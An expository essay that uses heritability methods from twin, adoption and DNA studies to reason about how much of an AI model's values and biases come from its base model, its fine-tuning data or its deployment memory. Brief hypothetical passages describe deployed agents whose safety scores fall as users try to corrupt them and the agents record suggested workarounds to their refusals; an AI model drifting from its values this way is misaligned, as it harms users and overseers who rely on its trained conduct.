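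The last error is to confuse correlations with averages. In 1949 Marie Skodak and Harold Skeels published a study that followed 100 adopted children in Iowa into adolescence. They had IQ scores for 63 of the birth mothers. The children's scores correlated about 0.4 with those of their birth mothers, whom most had never known, and hardly at all with the adoptive parents' education. The children's average IQ was about 106, while the birth mothers' was about 86. Correlations don't reflect that difference, so on their own they would suggest that the homes had done little.

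These findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on the averages of the two groups. If three mothers score 76, 86 and 96 and their children score 96, 106 and 116, the correlation is 1 even though every child scores 20 points higher than their mother. Good homes could have raised all the children's scores by a similar amount and left their order unchanged.

But we can't credit the homes with the whole 20 points. Roughly a third of the gap probably reflects the general rise in test scores between the two generations. Children of low-scoring mothers also tend to score closer to the average than their mothers do, wherever they grow up, and critics have argued that the study lost touch with more of the less able children. It is better to compare adopted children with their siblings who were not adopted. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across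 three generations* made this comparison in Sweden and found that the adopted siblings had fewer criminal convictions, more education and higher general intelligence. Selective placement could still explain part of these differences, since the children whom parents gave up or agencies placed may have differed from their siblings from the start.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. Suppose a company tests ten models for safety before release and again after six months of use, and each model's score falls by 20 points. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so someone who looked only at the correlation would report that values are stable and fixed by training, even though every model has become much less safe.

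### Two base models trained on each other's data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used the same four-cell layout as the French adoption study to investigate where language models get their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They trained each of two base models on each of two datasets, a method they call cross-tuning, to compare the effect of the model with that of the data. One such bias is framing bias, which might lead a model to prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

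The researchers used two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had originally used Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, to train OLMo to follow instructions. For T5, they had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers trained each base model on both datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. This gave them twelve models and let them see how much the results varied by chance.

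They then tested the models for 32 biases. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, one of which includes a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. To test for anchoring, they asked the model what level of resources to allocate, either directly or after first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shows the usual human bias, and a negative score means it errs in the opposite direction.

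Each model thus had a profile of 32 scores, and the question was whether profiles were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance from the members of the other group. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

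A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means a model is no closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, grouping by data gave 0.028, and grouping at random gave 0.014. A standard clustering algorithm that could divide the models in any way also reached 0.104. Models that outside developers made from two other bases, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

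The base model therefore mattered more than the data, but 0.104 is very close to zero. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 units apart, only slightly closer than models with different bases, which were 1.33 apart.

Itzhak and colleagues do not report variance shares, but we can make a rough estimate from another of their statistics, the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them. For two groups containing *n* models in total, the variance share of the grouping is

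$$\frac{CH}{CH + n - 2}$$

The index was 2.753 for base models, 1.651 for datasets and 1.069 for random groups. With twelve models, these values correspond to about 22%, 14% and 10% of the variation. Including the two original fine-tuned models lowers all three shares slightly. Random groups score as high as 10% because groups of only a few models will always differ somewhat by chance. So the base model explains perhaps 12 percentage points more than chance, and the data 4 or 5 points more. Together they leave most of the variation unexplained, and some of that must come from the random seeds.

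Like the Iowa correlations, the grouping also doesn't show changes that all the models share. If both datasets had made every model more biased by the same amount, the distances between models would be the same. Fine-tuning can change a model a great deal, as shown by scores on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one version of this test, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its developers gave it instruction training on Flan, and OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32 with Tulu-2.

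The two base models scored almost the same on this test before instruction training, but moved in opposite directions after it. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo-based models stayed negative and most of the T5-based models stayed positive. The change required instruction training, since neither base model showed the bias without it, but its direction depended mostly on the base model. This looks very much like a disposition that was already present in the base model but that testing the base model would have missed.

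This one example is weak evidence, though. The researchers examined only two biases in this way, and chose both because OLMo and T5 already differed on them, which makes a lasting difference easier to find. An untrained base model may also answer questions so poorly that it scores near zero whether or not it has the bias. And OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as training text, so "base model" covers several possible causes, much as "birth parents" covers both genes and the womb.

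### The same preferences taught to different models

An experiment on reward models comes closer to the question of value change than work on cognitive biases, which are not values. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. They usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Ideally, its scores would depend only on those people's preferences.

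In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model's values depend partly on the model it was built from. The researchers had ten leading reward models rank possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists often sort values into agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships, such as love and family). Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

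These ten models came from several developers who had used different data and methods, so the comparison had some of the problems of an adoption study with uncontrolled placement. The researchers therefore trained their own models, starting from small versions of Llama and Gemma and giving both the same preference data with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed early on. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama model came to favour "families" and "compromises". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and had not closed by the end.

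The researchers also trained on sets of roughly 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another source, and the gap took about 100,000 pairs to fade. When they added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, the gap between it and the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs. They also found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions of another group's reward models, which had been trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

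The starting models had already had instruction training, so the gap could have come from that rather than from pretraining. But the researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the versions that had only been pretrained, which makes pretraining the most likely source. They used fixed seeds and did not repeat each run with several different ones, which Itzhak and colleagues did, so it is harder to tell how much the gap would vary by chance. They also tested mainly one-word answers, and a gap that fades for agency and communion could persist for other values.

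We can't say what fraction of a reward model's values it inherits from its base model, because the fraction depends on the amount of training data. Suppose two base models start 10 points apart on a value scale and the choice of dataset contributes 9 units of variance. Each base is 5 points from their average, so the variance between bases is 25 and their share of the total is 25/34, or 74%. If more training narrows the gap to 2 points, the variance between bases falls to 1 and their share to 10%, even if the datasets still contribute 9. A researcher could therefore conclude that values are mostly inherited or mostly not, depending on when they stopped training.

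Both experiments also compared very few base models. Comparing two base models can show that the choice of base sometimes matters, but it is weak evidence about models in general, just as a study of two birth families would be weak evidence about people in general. Adding Qwen showed that 100,000 pairs are not always enough.

The datasets, like adoptive homes, cover a narrow range. Developers assembled all of them to make models more helpful or to teach them what people prefer, and none resembles the experience of an agent whose users spend months trying to corrupt it. We can therefore infer little from the small effect of swapping Flan for Tulu-2 about what would happen if one of the datasets were full of harmful answers.

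### From training to deployment

These results apply most directly to companies that keep training their models after release. If a company fine-tunes two models on the same customer feedback, it should not expect the models' values to converge, especially if it has only tens of thousands of examples. It should also test each model afterwards, because the belief-bias results suggest that two models with similar scores can respond to the same data in opposite ways.

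Unlike training data, notes stored in memory don't change a model's weights, so they can't gradually undo what it learned in training. They can still have a large effect while in use, as they did on the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied. The modest effect of swapping instruction datasets is therefore no reason to think that experience during deployment matters little. There is also no obvious way to convert months of note-taking into an equivalent number of preference pairs.

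*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) is the closest thing to an adoption study of memory. The researchers, who work for a company that sells a memory system, tested that system on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. An agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents, and a task counted as a success only if the agent left the bank's database in the correct state. After each failure, the researchers showed the agent the correct sequence of actions, and it wrote itself a short rule for next time.

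They did this with two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, then froze both sets of notes and let each model read the other's. Compared with having no memory, Mistral's success rate was 22.4 percentage points higher with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's was 6.6 points higher with Mistral's. Sonnet's own notes had helped raise its rate from 24.8% to 39.7%, although in that case it was still learning as it went.

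This shows that a model can use another model's experience, but the researchers measured success at banking tasks, not values. The format of the notes probably also helped. Each lesson had to be a single rule for what to do in a given situation, which left little room for the habits or attitudes of the model that wrote it. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse with another model's memories than with no memory, because the notes contained the first model's stylistic shortcuts along with useful knowledge.

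A similar swap could address a weakness in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, in which each Claude model read only its own notes. Suppose two models, A and B, do the same work and keep notes. A company then measures how many points each model loses on a value test, first with its own notes and then with the other model's. The figures here are invented.

| | Reads A's notes | Reads B's notes |
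|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 points lost | 12 points lost |
| Model B | 14 points lost | 6 points lost |

When each model reads its own notes, A loses 20 points and B loses 6, a difference of 14. Swapping the notes separates this difference into 6 points due to the model and 8 due to the notes. A loses 6 points more than B whichever notes they both read, and each model loses 8 points more with A's notes than with B's. This separation works only because the two effects simply add together in this table, which they may not do in practice.

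Even then, the company could not attribute the 8 points to experience alone. Both models did the same work, so A's notes were worse because of what A chose to write, and that choice may reflect its training. An agent writes much of its own memory, whereas an adopted child does not shape the home before arriving. To measure the effect of experience separately, the company would also have to give both models notes that neither of them wrote, as Shao and colleagues did when they showed the same histories to seven models.

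## Estimates from DNA, and why they disagree with twin studies

Twin and adoption researchers can estimate heritability without testing anyone's DNA, because they know how much DNA relatives share on average. Since genetic testing became cheap, other researchers have measured DNA directly. Their estimates are usually lower, often by half, and geneticists disagree about why.

Geneticists can now read almost the whole genome, but their answers still depend on whom they compare and how. The dispute is relevant to AI companies because they have complete access to their models' weights and might expect that access to show how much of a value change came from training.

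### Comparing strangers and comparing siblings

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. A variant is a place in the sequence where people differ, usually by one letter. Ordinary genetic tests cover mainly common variants. To measure the rare ones properly, researchers need whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly every letter.

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test a large number of people, one genetic variant at a time, to see whether carriers score higher or lower on some trait. Most effects are tiny, but researchers can add up thousands of them to get a polygenic score, a prediction of the trait from a person's DNA. According to *Missing Heritability*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the first polygenic score for years of schooling explained 2% of the variance, and by 2022 these scores explained 14%. But the last increase in sample size,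 from about one million people to three million, added only 2 percentage points, and twin studies put the heritability of schooling at about 40%.

Researchers can also estimate the total influence of the measured variants without working out which ones matter. Any two strangers are slightly more or less alike genetically than average, and if genes affect a trait, pairs with more similar DNA should have more similar scores. With scores scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the simplest version is

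$$\text{average of } y_i y_j = A\,\pi_{ij}$$

Here *y* is a person's score, π is the genetic similarity of two people (0 for an average pair of strangers, about 0.5 for siblings), and *A* is the share of the variance in scores that the measured variants explain. If the product of two people's scores averages 0.003 among pairs with a similarity of 0.01, then *A* is 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.30.

Both methods compare people from different families, so environmental effects can be counted as genetic. A variant that is more common in a region with good schools will predict education even if it has no effect on education. Geneticists call this population stratification. The estimates can also include the effects of parents' genes on the home, and of people choosing partners who resemble them.

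Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006), in *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability from Genome-Wide Identity-by-Descent Sharing between Full Siblings*, introduced a way to avoid most of these problems. Siblings share half of their parents' variants on average, but inheritance is partly random, so one pair may share 40% and another 60%. Neither the home nor the region has any influence on this. If π is the fraction a pair shares, the expected correlation is

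$$r(\pi) = A\,\pi + C$$

Suppose that siblings who share 40% of their DNA correlate 0.28 on a trait and those who share 60% correlate 0.36. The extra 0.2 of sharing raises the correlation by 0.08, so *A* is 0.40 and *C* is 0.12. The calculation resembles the one for twins, but it uses only ordinary siblings, so it doesn't need the equal-environments assumption. But most pairs share close to 50%, so researchers need a huge number of them.

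A more demanding method, relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR), needs DNA from people and their parents. Researchers compare people across families while controlling for the parents' genes, which leaves only the random part of inheritance.

| Method | Whom researchers compare | What can distort the estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common variants | Strangers | Region, ancestry, parents' genes, choice of partner | Most rare variants, most interactions between genes |
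| Whole-genome sequencing | Strangers | The same | The very rarest variants, most interactions |
| Sibling regression | Siblings who share more or less DNA | Siblings' influence on each other, choice of partner | Little, and it picks up some interactions |
| RDR | People whose parents' DNA is known | Choice of partner | Some of the very rarest variants, most interactions |

### The missing heritability

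Geneticists call the gap between family-based and DNA-based estimates "missing heritability", and it is wide for personality. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Schwaba and colleagues, 2026), the largest genetic study of personality, combined data on between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It found 1,260 variants associated with these traits. But common variants together account for only 7.4% to 10.6% of the variation, according to a press summary from Nature Asia, whereas twin and family studies give heritabilities of 30% to 50%.

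Xinhua's *Study finds more than 1,200 genetic variants linked to personality traits* (2026) quotes a higher figure, "up to 16 percent", from Michelle Lupton, one of the study's authors, and reports that she attributes the rest to the environment. But the rest also includes the effects of rare variants, interactions between genes, and errors in measuring personality, so it can't all be attributed to the environment.

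Whole-genome sequencing can test whether rare variants explain the gap. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the heritability of 34 traits by comparing 40 million variants in 347,630 unrelated people from the UK Biobank, a large British research database. They made a second estimate from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, based on how much resemblance falls as relatives become more distant.

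| Trait | Estimate from relatives | Estimate from sequenced DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Score on a short intelligence test | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On average, the sequenced variants accounted for 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare variants 20. For 15 of the traits, the estimates from DNA and from relatives were statistically indistinguishable, even though both were fairly precise.

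### Why both sides claim the 88%

*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, also from Astral Codex Ten, describes how believers in strong genetic influence and doubters both declared victory. The believers had always had to explain why nobody could find the genes. Now researchers had found nearly all of the expected genetic influence, and a good part of it was in rare variants, as the believers had predicted.

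The doubters pointed out that the benchmark was low. The UK Biobank has few twins, so Wainschtein and colleagues compared their result with heritabilities from ordinary relatives, which were only about 60% as high as typical twin estimates. Sequenced DNA accounted for 88% of that lower benchmark, or roughly half (53%) of the heritability expected from twin studies. For neuroticism, the estimates of 19% and 21% barely differ, but both are well below the 30% to 50% from twin and family studies of personality.

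Defenders of twin studies reply that the intelligence test was short and unreliable. Correcting for its reliability of 0.61 raises the heritability estimate from 33% to around 55%, which is within the usual range for twin studies. The correction is reasonable, but it can't explain why the study also gave low estimates for traits that laboratories measure well, such as white blood cell count.

### Do twin studies overstate genetic influence?

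The geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of about two. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, he averages the heritability estimates from each of three large projects: one that used RDR in Iceland, one that used sibling regression on customers of the testing company 23andMe, and the UK Biobank study. Each average was about 30%. Estimates from ordinary relatives averaged 41% to 42%, and published twin estimates for the same traits averaged 50% to 60%. Gusev attributes the difference to environments that relatives share, and argues that twin researchers have counted the effects of these environments as genetic.

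Some people who defend the twin figures hope that still rarer variants will explain the missing heritability. A variant usually stays rare because natural selection keeps removing it, so if rare variants explained most of a trait's heritability, selection against them would have to be strong. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* uses published estimates of the strength of selection to calculate that variants with a frequency below 0.5% account for between 9% and 25% of heritability. Even at the upper end, including them would raise an estimate of 20% only to about 27%. When Wainschtein and colleagues looked at variants rarer than those in their main analysis, the results for most traits changed little, but they warn that methods for such variants are unreliable.

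Non-additive effects are a more serious possibility. They inflate twin estimates, as the twin formulas showed, but most DNA-based methods miss them because strangers share almost no combinations of variants. Both figures could then be correct, because the twin figure would include effects that the DNA figure was not meant to measure.

*Missing Heritability* cites education in Iceland as possible evidence for this. Sibling regression, which detects some interactions, gave a heritability of 40%, and RDR, which detects hardly any, gave 17%, but the margins of error were 15 and 9 percentage points, so the true values could be close. The two methods agree when averaged over many traits, which suggests that interactions usually matter little. Body mass index may be an exception, since Gusev reports 39% to 55% from sibling regression and 29% to 34% from RDR and whole-genome sequencing. An older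 Icelandic study of 38,167 people, *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability*, found that close relatives were more alike than their measured DNA would predict, and concluded that shared environments were the main reason.

The newest evidence is the large sibling study that Turkheimer discusses, a preprint by Yengo and colleagues titled *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* (2026). They applied sibling regression to 14 traits. Their heritability estimates included 0.34 for taking up smoking, 0.18 for alcohol consumption, 0.27 for number of children and 0.48 for whether people prefer to talk or to listen. They also reported that shared environments contributed significantly to behaviour, which may have inflated earlier estimates from comparisons between families.

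Turkheimer notes that four traits in the published version, including number of children and physical activity, were not significantly heritable by the paper's own standards. He objects most to the researchers' use of a single question, about talking or listening, as a measure of personality. This measure had the highest heritability of any behavioural trait. Without it, half of the behavioural traits would show no significant heritability, and only smoking would be both significant and above 0.2. The study also left out education and intelligence, the most disputed traits, because of restrictions on the data.

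Turkheimer concludes that behaviour is heritable, but only about half as heritable as twin studies indicated, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. That seems right, and it is more cautious than Gusev's conclusion. The DNA-based methods agree well on average, and the effects of rare variants appear too small to explain why twin estimates are higher. But the three projects measured different traits in different countries, and nobody has applied all the methods to the same people.

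Two puzzling results also remain. In Iceland, the heritability of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was less than half the usual twin estimate of 55%, and it is hard to see how parents or partner choice could explain the gap. For intelligence, the only sibling-regression study that *Missing Heritability* found estimated heritability at 75%, with a margin of error of 20 points. The same study's estimate for education was 8%.

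### Genetic prediction inside families

Comparing siblings also shows how much of a polygenic score's predictive power comes from the environment. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* (Starr, Ruks and colleagues, 2025) studied 8,115 fraternal twins aged 7 to 19 in Britain, the United States, Sweden and Germany. Fraternal twins have different polygenic scores but the same parents, so differences in family income can't explain why the twin with the higher score does better at school.

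In the sample as a whole, the correlation between polygenic scores and achievement ranged from 0.16 to 0.37, depending on age and country, so the scores explained about 3% to 14% of the variance (the square of the correlation). The predictions were weaker within families. Starr and colleagues attributed 10% to 65% of the overall prediction to environmental confounding, and family socio-economic status accounted for 29% to 100% of that confounding. The results did not vary systematically with age or type of school system, and the researchers call explanations of the confounding speculative.

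Other traits are less affected. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* compared 178,076 siblings on 25 traits. The estimated effects of genetic variants shrank for seven traits, including height, education, cognitive ability and smoking, but changed much less for most clinical measures, such as blood fats. In the Big Five study, many genetic associations with personality also remained when researchers compared relatives.

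An association between DNA and a trait can therefore be real even when we don't know how much of the trait's variance is genetic. Schwaba and colleagues have good evidence that DNA is related to personality for reasons other than the family home, but we can't tell from this whether the heritability of extraversion is nearer 10% or 50%.

### What access to the weights can't settle

An AI company could adapt these designs to study value change, although this is a proposal and not a published result. In an association study, it would collect many released models, measure how far each one's values had changed in use, and look for features of the weights that predicted the change. Models from one developer share many of these features, and they may also have similar customers. If those customers are unusually hostile, a harmless feature of the developer's models will predict value change, just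 as a harmless genetic variant can predict education.

To do the equivalent of comparing siblings, the company could fine-tune one base model many times with different random seeds, put every version through the same recorded deployment, and check whether versions with more of the feature changed more. It could also alter the feature in one copy and run the deployment again, which geneticists can't do with people.

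These designs can disagree even if the company carries them out perfectly. In the invented example, checkpoints A and B each did both jobs, and the checkpoint accounted for 80% of the variance in points lost. When a second copy of A replaced B, it accounted for none. Suppose the company instead only surveys its customers, and finds that those with hostile users all chose A and the others all chose B. A then always loses 19 points and B always loses 1, so the checkpoint accounts for 100% of the variance.

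All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company that says differences in value change were "mostly trained in" should therefore state which models it compared, in which deployments, and who assigned the models to those deployments.

Better access to the weights would not remove this problem. Wainschtein and colleagues had nearly complete genomes, but their heritability estimates for education and intelligence depended heavily on how they adjusted for geography. According to Gusev, estimates from the same DNA ranged from 48% to 61% before any adjustment for ancestry or birthplace, and fell to about a third after the fullest adjustment. For height, the estimate also depended on the formula. One standard method gave 0.71 and another gave 0.86, mainly because tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which affects the two methods differently. After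 a correction for this, the second method gave 0.70.

A change in a model's values may lie outside its weights, as when an agent's values shift because of its stored notes. A researcher who understood the weights perfectly could predict how the agent would respond to any set of notes, but not which notes it would accumulate with a particular customer. To calculate a variance share, the company would also need records of what its models encountered in use and a fair way to compare models that encountered different things.

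## What a heritability figure does not say

Even a sound heritability estimate does not show that nobody can change a trait, or that one group is genetically inferior to another, though people have used such estimates to argue both. These are errors even when the effects of genes and environment simply add, and interactions between the two make them worse. An AI company could make either error about its models.

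### One person's IQ has no heritability

In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray put the heritability of IQ at 60% among white Americans. *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996), by the philosopher Ned Block, quotes Murray telling an interviewer that this meant "60 percent of the IQ in any given person". Murray complained that critics had taken this out of context, since he had also said the balance between genes and environment could vary a lot from person to person.

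Heritability describes differences within a population, so it can't be a percentage of one person's IQ. In the ACE model, the genetic and environmental parts of a score are distances from the population average, and they can have opposite signs. If a woman's genes put her 10 points above average and her environment takes 10 points away, her IQ is 100, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it came from her genes.

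The invented case of two checkpoints and two jobs shows the same problem. Checkpoint A lost 19 points in the hostile job, 9 more than average. The checkpoint contributed 6 of those 9 points and the job 3, so the checkpoint's share of the excess is two-thirds, although its share of the variance is 80%. In the routine job, A lost 13 points, 3 more than average, because the checkpoint added 6 to the average loss and the job subtracted 3. By the same calculation, the checkpoint would be responsible for 200% of the excess and the job for −100%.

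### A heritable trait can still change

Babies with phenylketonuria inherit two faulty copies of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. A diet low in phenylalanine, started soon after birth, largely prevents the damage. If nobody had discovered the diet, differences in who suffered this damage would be almost entirely genetic, even though the diet would work just as well if someone tried it.

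This diet helps only people with the disorder, so it is a case of interaction. A highly heritable trait can also change when the environment affects everyone in the same way. According to Block, the average IQ of 18-year-old Dutch men rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the variance and the heritability stay the same.

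Heritability also can't show the effect of something that hardly anyone has tried. A comment on *Genetic nature is cultural too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example in which huge doses of vitamin K make people much taller, but almost nobody takes them. A heritability study would find that the environment contributed little to differences in height, which wouldn't help parents who wanted tall children.

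A company would make this mistake if it concluded from the checkpoint's 80% share that it had to retrain its models, when deleting the agents' notes would restore every score. But like the diet, deleting the notes works only as long as the company keeps doing it.

Low heritability also doesn't mean that a trait is easy to change. The number of arms a person has has low heritability, but doctors can't regrow a missing arm. Similarly, if further training after release changes a model's weights, the change comes from deployment experience, but the company may still find it hard to reverse.

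### The figure changes with the population

Suppose a trait's genetic variance and environmental variance are both 4. Its heritability is then 4/8, or 50%. If people's environments become more alike and the environmental variance falls to 1, heritability rises to 4/5, or 80%, even though the genes and their effects are the same as before.

Published estimates of the heritability of years of education range from 23% to 80%, according to *Nature, Nurture, and the Meaning of Educational Attainment* (Arpawong, Gatz and colleagues, 2023). Estimates for one sex can be lower, as in a twin study they cite that put heritability at 18% for women and 38% for men in Minnesota, and at 45% for women and 48% for men in Finland. The shared environment explained 50% of the variance among the Minnesota women and 25% among the Minnesota men. Arpawong and colleagues argue that the women's environments probably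 varied more, which would lower their heritability even if genes had the same influence on both sexes.

We can't confirm this from the percentages alone. If the genetic variance was the same for both sexes, the environmental variance must have been 2.8 times as large among the women as among the men, but checking that requires the variances themselves, which studies of education seldom report. Arpawong and colleagues estimated them for 3,552 American twins and siblings who were in high school in 1960. Heritability was 40% for women and 58% for men, but the genetic variance also differed, being smaller among women from all but the best-off households. So the effect of genes apparently depended on the environment, and differences in environmental variance did not fully explain the gap in heritability.

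Changes in environmental variance might also explain why the heritability of IQ rises with age. Block cites figures of under 20% in infancy, about 50% in adolescence and 80% by age 50 among Swedish twins. Byrnes explained such increases by suggesting that people gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. Block suggests that adults in industrialised countries live in more similar environments than children do, since some parents talk to their children constantly and others barely at all.

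A company would be wrong to measure a checkpoint's variance share in its own tests and expect the same share among its customers. If hostile users had lowered each agent's score by 12 points instead of 6 in the invented case, the variance between jobs would have been 36 instead of 9. The checkpoint's share would then have fallen from 80% to 50%, even though the two checkpoints were the same.

### Differences within groups and gaps between them

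*The Bell Curve* also argued that genes probably explained part of the 15-point gap between the average IQ scores of black and white Americans. Arthur Jensen had made a similar argument in 1969. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied a year later with an example about corn, which Block retells.

If we grow two handfuls of genetically varied seed from the same bag, one in a good nutrient solution and the other in a poor one, the second group will be stunted. If conditions are uniform within each group, all the differences in height within a group are genetic, so heritability is 100% in both. But the gap between the groups is entirely environmental. This doesn't require any interaction between genes and environment, since the poor solution might make every plant 30 centimetres shorter. The stunted plants could even have better genes for height.

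Herrnstein and Murray made a more careful argument. They calculated that if the environment explained the whole 15-point gap, the average black American's environment would have to be at the sixth percentile of white Americans' environments, which they found implausible. The calculation assumes a heritability of 60%. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. If 60% of that is genetic, the environmental variance is 90 and its standard deviation is about 9.5. The gap is then about 1.6 environmental standard deviations, and about 6% of a normal distribution lies more than that far below the mean.

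Block replies that environments can differ by this much. On the same scale, the Dutch increase of 21 points is 2.2 standard deviations, which would put 99% of the 1982 group in a better environment than the average man of 1952, only a generation earlier. He adds that measures such as parental income do not capture the effect of belonging to a group that others treat as inferior. His answer is convincing. We can use a heritability figure from within one group to help calculate how large an environmental difference would have to be to explain a gap, but we need other evidence to establish whether that difference exists.

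Suppose a company runs the same ten checkpoints at a bank and at a games studio. If the agents within each firm do identical work, the checkpoint explains 100% of the differences within each firm, apart from chance. If the agents at the studio lose 15 points more on average, training can't explain that gap, because both firms use the same checkpoints.

### When genes work through other people

In his 1972 book *Inequality*, the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that bars red-haired children from school, according to *Reading questions #14* (2023), a handout for a philosophy course. If schooling raises IQ, genes for red hair will predict low IQ there. Block uses a harsher version in which adults beat red-haired children over the head. Red-haired identical twins would both score low whichever home they grew up in, so a twin study would count the effect as genetic, even if every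 red-haired child lost the same number of points.

Block says that this makes heritability "a lousy scientific concept". If researchers discovered that adults were beating red-haired children, they would probably stop counting the effect as genetic, but they would still count similar effects they didn't know about as genetic. For example, adults might pay more attention to attractive children, which might raise the children's IQ.

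The standard definition includes such effects, as in the case of the strong-willed children, but Block's objection still matters to anyone looking for a remedy. In Jencks's society the obvious remedy is to let red-haired children go to school, and nobody could learn that from a heritability figure.

In a model, the equivalent of red hair could be a manner of speaking. Suppose one checkpoint refuses requests more curtly than another. Annoyed users push harder, the agent records the workarounds they suggest, and its value score falls. The analysis would attribute the difference in scores to the checkpoint, even though training had not weakened its values. The company might be able to fix the problem by rewording the refusals.

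### Nearly everything is heritable

In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), Turkheimer summarised decades of research in three "laws":

- All human behavioural traits are heritable.
- Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do.
- A substantial part of the variation in complex behaviour comes from neither genes nor families.

The first law is only that genetic variation affects every behavioural trait to some degree. *Heritability* points out that even divorce is heritable, because genes influence personality and looks, which affect marriages. Block puts the heritability of occupational status at 40%, although no gene makes people work in a printed-circuit factory. If every trait is somewhat heritable, we learn little from finding that a particular trait is.

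Turkheimer argues that the laws also don't make genes more fundamental than environments. Genetic influence is easier to measure because identical twins exist. There are no "identical environmental twins", people with different genes whose experiences match moment by moment. If there were, researchers could measure the total effect of the environment just as precisely, but they would understand just as little about how it worked. AI researchers don't have to accept this imbalance, because they can create something close to environmental twins by replaying one recorded deployment to several different checkpoints.

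If heritability is not zero, we can't assume that the home explains why children resemble the parents who raised them, which is why adoption studies are useful. But an AI company learns little from finding only that "the model matters", because any two checkpoints will probably differ in some behaviour.

### Two studies of AI agents

Two studies from 2026 measured how much agents' behaviour differs according to the underlying model, and their figures resemble heritabilities. Neither study measured value change, because neither tested the same agents before and after some experience.

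Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents carrying out tasks from 21 public benchmarks for *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. The records covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The researchers calculated 318 features from a sample of 27,803 records. Some features describe an agent's actions, such as how often it makes a plan, and others describe its language, such as how often it writes "we".

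The researchers first subtracted the average effect of each kind of task and each harness. They then kept only the features that passed three tests:

- Different runs of a model on the same kind of task gave similar results (a reliability of at least 0.7).
- Differences between models carried over from one kind of task to another (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- Differences between models made up at least 10% of the remaining variance.

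Only 79 features passed. The model's share of the variance was 49% for the use of "we", 24% for planning and 13% for politeness. The researchers conclude that each model has a stable profile, which they call "a property of the model itself".

The consistency across tasks is good evidence that training leaves models with lasting habits, but the shares are easy to misread. None is below 10% because the researchers discarded the features with lower shares, and they report that most shares were close to zero before they did so. The planning figure also depends on labels from another AI model. On a sample of 56 steps, that model's agreement with a human was only 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

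The shares are also fractions of the variance left after the researchers removed the effects of tasks and harnesses. Suppose that remaining variance in planning is 100 units, and the model accounts for 24 of them. If more varied deployments added another 100 units, and the effects simply summed, the model's share would fall to 24/200, or 12%. The same doubling of variance would reduce its share for "we" from 49% to about 25%. But if the researchers subtracted the average effect of each deployment, as they did with tasks and harnesses, they would still report 24% and 49%. Subtracting these averages is a sensible way to compare models under equal conditions, but the resulting shares don't measure how much of the difference between a company's agents in actual use is associated with the model.

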